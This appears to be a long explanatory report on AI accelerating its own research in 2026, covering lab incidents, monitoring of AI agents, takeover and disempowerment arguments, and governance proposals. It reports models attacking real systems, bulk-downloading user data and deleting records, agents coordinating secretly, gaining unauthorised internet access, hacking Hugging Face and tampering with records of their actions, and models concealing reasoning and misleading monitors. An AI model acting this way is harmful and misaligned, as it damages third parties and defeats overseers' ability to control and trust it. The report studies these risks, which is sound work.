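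Anthropic first said the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew this explanation in September after further experiments. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier part of the session. When researchers reran the session with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

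Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.7 showed recklessness more plainly. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

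These incidents are not evidence that the models had a hidden long-term aim. The models did not go beyond their assigned task, try to conceal their actions or coordinate with other agents. They were following instructions to hack something, and they lacked the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. After the first disclosures, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

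Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. Monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the situation as not real. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

An incident at OpenAI was in some ways less reassuring than Anthropic's. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation, communicated through a makeshift message board. They gained access to the internet without permission, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions. This still looks like an attempt to pass a test rather than to seize power,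 but it shows that agents can coordinate and interfere with oversight even when their goal is ordinary.

People also needed a long time to find out what had happened, which would be more dangerous in a faster transition.

| What people did in 2026 | Time it took | Progress in that time at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic corrected its first explanation of the incidents | about 6 weeks | about 14 months |
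| METR studied the acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | about 2 years |
| Anthropic discovered the fourth incident, which happened in January | about 7 months | almost 6 years |

Automatic monitors that block actions as they happen would be weakened least by a faster pace. But people have to decide what the monitors should detect, and they learn that partly from investigations like these.

### Larger jumps, and models that stay inside

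Society has learned about AI partly by living with each generation before the next arrives. If a company releases a model every four months and progress becomes ten times as fast, each release will bring as much change as 40 months did before. The company could keep the changes small by releasing a model every 12 days, but people would then have only 12 days to learn from each. Ord argues that an explosion could therefore remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. His argument holds only if moderately powerful systems would provide useful warnings and people would act on them.

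A second argument is that an AI system could go wrong and start causing harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Companies use their most capable systems internally first, often giving them access to the code and computers that produce the next model. According to The Indian Express, the models behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased. The company finished training three of them between July and October 2026.

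Delaying a release can still make people safer. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, according to a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the meantime, selected partners used the models to strengthen their defences. But if AI progress were ten times faster, the same four-month delay would leave the public models behind the internal ones by more than three years of progress at the current pace.

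In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. The report drew on more than two dozen people, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried mainly that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to cheat and get round safeguards, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some models, they said, give misleading explanations to satisfy the people who monitor them.

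One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", as IBTimes UK (2026) reported. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

Anonymous accounts are weak evidence about how often models deceive, because outsiders can't see the tests or tell how typical the speakers are. But the report fits some published evidence. Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own safety documentation, say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. The claim about concealed reasoning goes further than Anthropic's September assessment, which found no attempt to hide actions, but that assessment covered older models.

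Keeping such models inside the company would protect the public from people who might misuse them, but would not remove the danger of misalignment. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one option under discussion is to offer the models only through limited applications for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. Outsiders have been able to examine some internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, was a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But an intelligence explosion that began between two such assessments might be mostly over before the next one.

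### Competition and delegation

Companies might understand all these risks and still take them. At the old pace, a company that stops for an eight-week safety review falls eight weeks behind a rival that does not. At ten times the pace, it falls behind by what used to be 18 months of progress. Acceleration therefore makes a careful review more valuable, but it also puts a company that stops for one further behind. If companies believe that a small lead could become decisive, and cannot tell whether their rivals are being careful, each has a reason to be less careful itself, even if they would all prefer to go slowly.

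David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in a statement quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Some employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profits first. But Amodei says that holding back the Mythos-class models probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. Business Today reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen its security, and OpenAI says that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

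So companies do sometimes accept real setbacks for safety. But these delays lasted months, when progress was roughly twice as fast as before, and the pressure not to delay would be much greater in a tenfold acceleration. Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. Even a company that cares about safety can therefore conclude that it must not fall behind.

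Control can also pass to AI without anyone deciding to give it up. An AI system starts by making suggestions that people check. As the suggestions improve, checking them seems less worth the delay. Suppose a manager spends eight hours a day approving an AI system's decisions. If the number of decisions rises from 100 a day to 1,000, the time for each falls from almost five minutes to less than 30 seconds. The manager still approves every decision but understands few of them. Each reduction in checking may be reasonable, because the AI usually makes better decisions than a hurried person. But people may lose the skills and staff they would need to take the work back if the AI turned out to be unreliable.

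Something like this has begun in software, where Anthropic had Claude check proposed code because people could not review it fast enough. This step is limited and fairly easy to reverse while plenty of engineers can still read the code. It would be harder to reverse after several generations of AI had written and checked most of the system.

### A few people with unchecked power

An AI system that obeys perfectly could still be dangerous, because it might obey only a few people. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between governments, companies and states work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outperform everyone else. Whoever controlled the leading AI during an intelligence explosion might gain that ability.

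An intelligence explosion could let a country turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack the country beforehand, so the prospect of an explosion could be dangerous even if none occurred. A group with secret access to the best AI systems could use them to manipulate important decision-makers. In the longer run, governments that automated their work would need the cooperation of fewer people. A would-be dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders, and AI systems could replace many of them.

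The argument assumes that one group gets so far ahead that the others cannot catch up or defend themselves. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI could help preserve existing checks, and that better AI may favour defenders in some fields. Competitors have so far stayed within months of the leaders. In an intelligence explosion, though, a lead of a few months could be enough, and a company's knowledge would spread more slowly if it kept its best models to itself.

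Reducing the danger of concentrated power can make the other dangers worse, and vice versa. Putting AI development under one cautious authority would reduce the pressure to cut corners but give that authority enormous power. Spreading advanced AI widely would limit any one group's power but increase the number of developers who could lose control of their systems.

### Will the rest of the world move too slowly?

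The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and adoption is usually slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work around them. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

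On this view, organisations would try an AI system on less important tasks before putting it in charge of anything important, and one that behaved badly would never get more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that control does not depend entirely on giving a model the right aims, because people can also limit what it has access to, monitor it, and design the systems around it so that a failure does little damage. They distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world, and think people can keep power from AI even as it becomes more capable.

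This objection has fit the wider economy well, where the effects of AI on output and employment were still small in October 2026. It is weaker for AI companies, which both invent the technology and use it first. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code. The software loop could run for a long time inside such companies before slow adoption elsewhere did much to restrain it.

Trust is also harder to build gradually when models change quickly. Suppose a bank requires a year of good behaviour before it lets an AI system approve payments. If AI progress became ten times faster, a model that passed would be out of date by what used to be ten years of progress. The bank could keep the rule and use old models, or trust a new model based on its predecessor's record. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the bank should keep the rule, and that regulators can require it to. The main disagreement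 is probably over whether enough organisations would keep such rules while their competitors moved ahead.

Physical delays are a further reason for doubt. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance take time. These delays make a sudden arrival of entirely new weapons or factories less likely, but they give less protection against an AI system that uses what already exists. Mythos 5 did not need to build anything to get into a security company's database, and the company had not chosen to adopt it. The same delays would also slow physical defences such as vaccines.

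### Losing control without an explosion

Paul Christiano, who made the case for a slow takeoff, warned in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that people could lose control of AI without any sudden jump in its ability. One concern was that training rewards AI for results people can measure rather than for what they want. Another was that AI might learn to seek influence because doing so helps it score well. The first problem resembles the reward gaming that employees described to Axios, and it could become dangerous even at the present pace of progress if models became capable enough.

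Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even without a takeover. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where elections do not. Culture spreads through human minds, so ideas that are very harmful to the people who hold them tend to spread poorly.

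If AI takes over these roles, people are no longer needed, and much of the pressure to serve them disappears. Suppose a government that gets most of its income from wage taxes starts getting 90% of it from a few highly automated companies. It could then neglect its citizens without losing much revenue, but not those companies, much as some governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. Losing influence in one area could also make it harder for people to resist losing it in the others. Companies could use their wealth to influence the law, and AI-produced media could persuade people that the changes were good for them.

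This scenario requires that AI can replace people in most of these roles more cheaply, that institutions respond to the resulting incentives, and that people fail to coordinate against it. It does not require a deceptive AI or a sudden jump in ability. The failure to coordinate is the most doubtful premise, because people could still own the companies, vote for taxes on them and share out the income, and AI could help citizens understand and oppose what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would have to do this through the same institutions that were becoming less dependent on them.

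Humans could therefore lose control without an intelligence explosion, but an explosion could also make this route harder to escape. If AI replaced workers over 40 years, governments could try different policies and copy those that worked. But if AI became able to replace workers within two years, most governments might still be debating their first policy when ordinary citizens began to lose their bargaining power.

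## What could keep the transition slow enough to govern?

Governments would cope better with a fast transition if they prepared before it began. That is the main recommendation of Chan, Winter and colleagues in their September 2026 paper. The more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). They set out three priorities:

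- Governments should be able to see how far companies have automated AI research. Companies would report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, and some might have auditors working inside them, much as nuclear power stations have resident inspectors.
- Governments should develop ways to constrain an explosion, such as safety requirements for further development, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the option to pause particular projects in data centres.
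- Society should prepare for the effects. Governments would write emergency plans, fund medical defences against AI-designed diseases, and make sure that citizens have AI tools to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The authors want governments to prepare these measures now and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks appears. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," they write. On their central assumptions, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A law that took two years to pass and enforce would arrive too late if legislators began work only at full automation. The authors also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

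### What would people have to measure?

Automated research happens inside companies and could advance considerably before outsiders noticed. Chan, Winter and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover this internal use or do not specify which figures companies must report. Four quantities would be especially useful for judging whether the feedback loop is getting stronger.

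| Quantity | What it would help to show | What companies had published by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research automated | how much of the work still depends on people | Anthropic: Claude led 26% in August. OpenAI: 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work |
| Speed of research | whether automation is producing faster progress | Anthropic: faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast in August |
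| Generation time | whether training runs and slow experiments still hold the loop back | not among the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September |
| Computing power spent on AI researchers | how strongly better AI feeds back into research | OpenAI: 100-fold growth in six months, with no starting level |

The most important missing figure is probably how a company divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI researchers. Without it, nobody can estimate the returns to research well.

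*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, because any one of them could mislead. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing. On the budget figures that Ho and Whitfill used, OpenAI's share in 2024 was about 59%. If that rose to 90%, AI might be replacing researchers, or the company might just be running larger experiments. A breakdown of how the company used its chips would help to show which.

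Several of the measures concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people who understand it. It can also narrow the gap, because people can monitor AI agents continuously, which human employees would not accept.

Anthropic has begun to publish figures on oversight. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions that month. Another system examined completed work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reached a person.

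A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses much of their misbehaviour. To find out, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest telling an AI to sabotage research in a safe copy of the company's systems and counting how often the monitor catches it. Suppose it caught 80% of these attempts. If real misbehaviour were equally easy to detect, and all 20,000 blocked actions were real misbehaviour, the monitor would have missed about 5,000 more.

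Counting incidents also requires a common definition. Olson's *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases are not known to have caused real-world harm, so the total is a poor measure of the danger.

### What triggers the companies' own rules?

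Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI research. The companies revise these documents often. The table gives thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

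| Company | Trigger | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "dramatic acceleration": effective compute grows as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 | security that can resist theft by states, and probably a written case that the risks are under control |
| OpenAI, "high" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | stronger security |
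| OpenAI, "critical" | a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, "acceleration" | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
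| Google DeepMind, "automation" | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | still stronger security, and the same kind of review |

If AI tripled the pace of research, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet the speed test for OpenAI's critical level. That level is also the only one of these thresholds that calls for an immediate halt. The others mainly call for better protection, so a company that had it could keep accelerating.

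Anthropic may already have passed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought so after reading her colleagues' study of the company, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the study compared progress on a capability index with the pace since March 2024, while the 2024 policy defined the threshold by effective compute and an earlier period. Converting between the two measures requires judgement. After METR published its findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would report where it stood, according to ETV Bharat.

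OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that companies will follow their own rules even when that means holding back a product. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

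However, OpenAI itself wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision. Its sacrifice was also limited, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision was about a release, while an intelligence explosion would depend mainly on what a company did with its models internally.

OpenAI's pause in the summer came closer to testing a limit on research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. On 7 August, it restricted Astra further because early evidence suggested that the model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

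In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, raising the amount used for those by 17%. This made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on the most worrying model, but a rule meant to slow research as a whole would have to cover every model.

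### Speed limits, pauses and limits on computing power

A speed limit would restrict how fast AI capabilities could grow. Suppose the limit were one point a month on the Epoch index, and a company's AI found enough improvements in January to add ten points. The company would have to spread them over ten months. But it could save up further improvements during that time and make a very large jump if the limit ever ended.

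Auditors would therefore have to examine unreleased models and new training methods, and check how quickly the company was accumulating improvements. Their tests would also have to detect models that deliberately performed badly. Even then, a single index could miss rapid progress in a narrow but dangerous field, such as hacking.

A pause at a set level would be simpler to define. Governments might agree that a company must stop scaling up automated research once AI leads half of it, and may resume when auditors are satisfied with the safeguards. The Decoder reports that Anthropic argued in June for making such a pause possible, so that society and safety research could catch up. Auditors with access to a company's internal records could check that the relevant work had stopped, and data centre operators could help to shut it down. The main difficulty would be deciding what counts as AI research,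 since the same agents can improve a training method and fix an ordinary website.

Limits on computing power have the advantage that chips are physical objects and can be tracked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location reporting into chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and hostile states. The same records could help to verify a limit on AI development, but inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing.

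Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit on compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute after one year and nine times as much after two. To hold effective compute steady, governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year. During an explosion, they would have to cut it much faster and would have less time to measure efficiency.

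### Could states deter one another?

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can stop a race between states. They expect states to restrain one another through threats, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state would try to use AI to gain control over the others, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by secretly corrupting training runs or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres.

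Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a rival has a reason to act whether or not a state's AI project succeeds. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. They think sabotage is relatively easy and that leading AI powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that states agree on how they would escalate, allow some transparency into data centres and build those centres far from cities.

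States would have to rely largely on spies to verify each other's restraint, and spies would struggle to track a software explosion because a decisive improvement might consist of a few files. A state could notice the explosion too late to prevent it, or mistake ordinary research for an attempt at domination and start a war. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that governments clarify in advance whether and how they would use such threats, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

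### The call for a slowdown and what followed

In early September 2026, OpenAI said that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards it. Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and that agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe if they were more capable.

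Amodei did not want to stop training altogether. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous agents. By 2026 an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could, he thought, greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
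2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the proposal. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Amodei wanted regulation to enforce it, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could set a safe pace themselves. President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

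On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome official guidance. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because competitors would not need to make agreements with each other.

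Despite Trump's earlier response, the White House and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps could help people see what companies are doing, but they do not limit the pace of research.

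Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally.

### Would restraint help less careful rivals?

If careful companies slow down, less careful ones may overtake them. A lead gives them some room to slow down, but not much. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind and American companies halve their pace, the lead lasts 14 months. The Americans would make only seven months of progress in that time, which gives them seven extra months for safety work, less than the year or two that Amodei wants. They cannot gain more time than their original lead, however they schedule the slowdown.

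The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how Amodei would try to lengthen the lead through tighter chip export controls, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Chinese companies might also slow down if they could no longer copy a fast-moving leader. But the same policies make agreement with China harder. Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

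Within the United States, a rule that applied to every leading company would keep careful ones from falling behind less careful rivals. Critics suspect that it would also protect leading companies from new competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest reducing that burden by applying the strictest requirements only to companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above a set threshold.

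### Rules before the evidence is in

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, takes seriously the objection that early rules may be badly designed and needlessly obstruct progress. But he thinks waiting for mature research on the risks could take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and revise them often, much as they release early versions of their products. Governments could encourage this instead of choosing between detailed regulation and doing nothing.

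Revising rules from one version to the next is a good way to learn while progress is fairly steady. During an explosion there might be no time for a second version, and a company could also use a revision to weaken a rule that had become inconvenient. Governments could partly address this by preparing emergency powers in advance, which would let them test the procedures before they need them and wait for stronger evidence before slowing development.

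### Can secret research be audited?

Companies have good reasons to withhold the figures that auditors would most like to publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study to protect commercial secrets and to avoid speeding up other developers. Publishing everything could therefore have encouraged the acceleration that the study was meant to monitor.

Confidential reporting avoids some of this conflict. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures privately and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. METR also had the right to say when Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, so readers at least knew where the gaps were.

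They would also have to trust the auditor. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, especially when the company proposing the slowdown is ahead and about to go public. Government supervisors would depend less on the companies, but they would need enough technical staff to understand what they were seeing and the legal power to stop a project, which an auditor working by invitation does not have.
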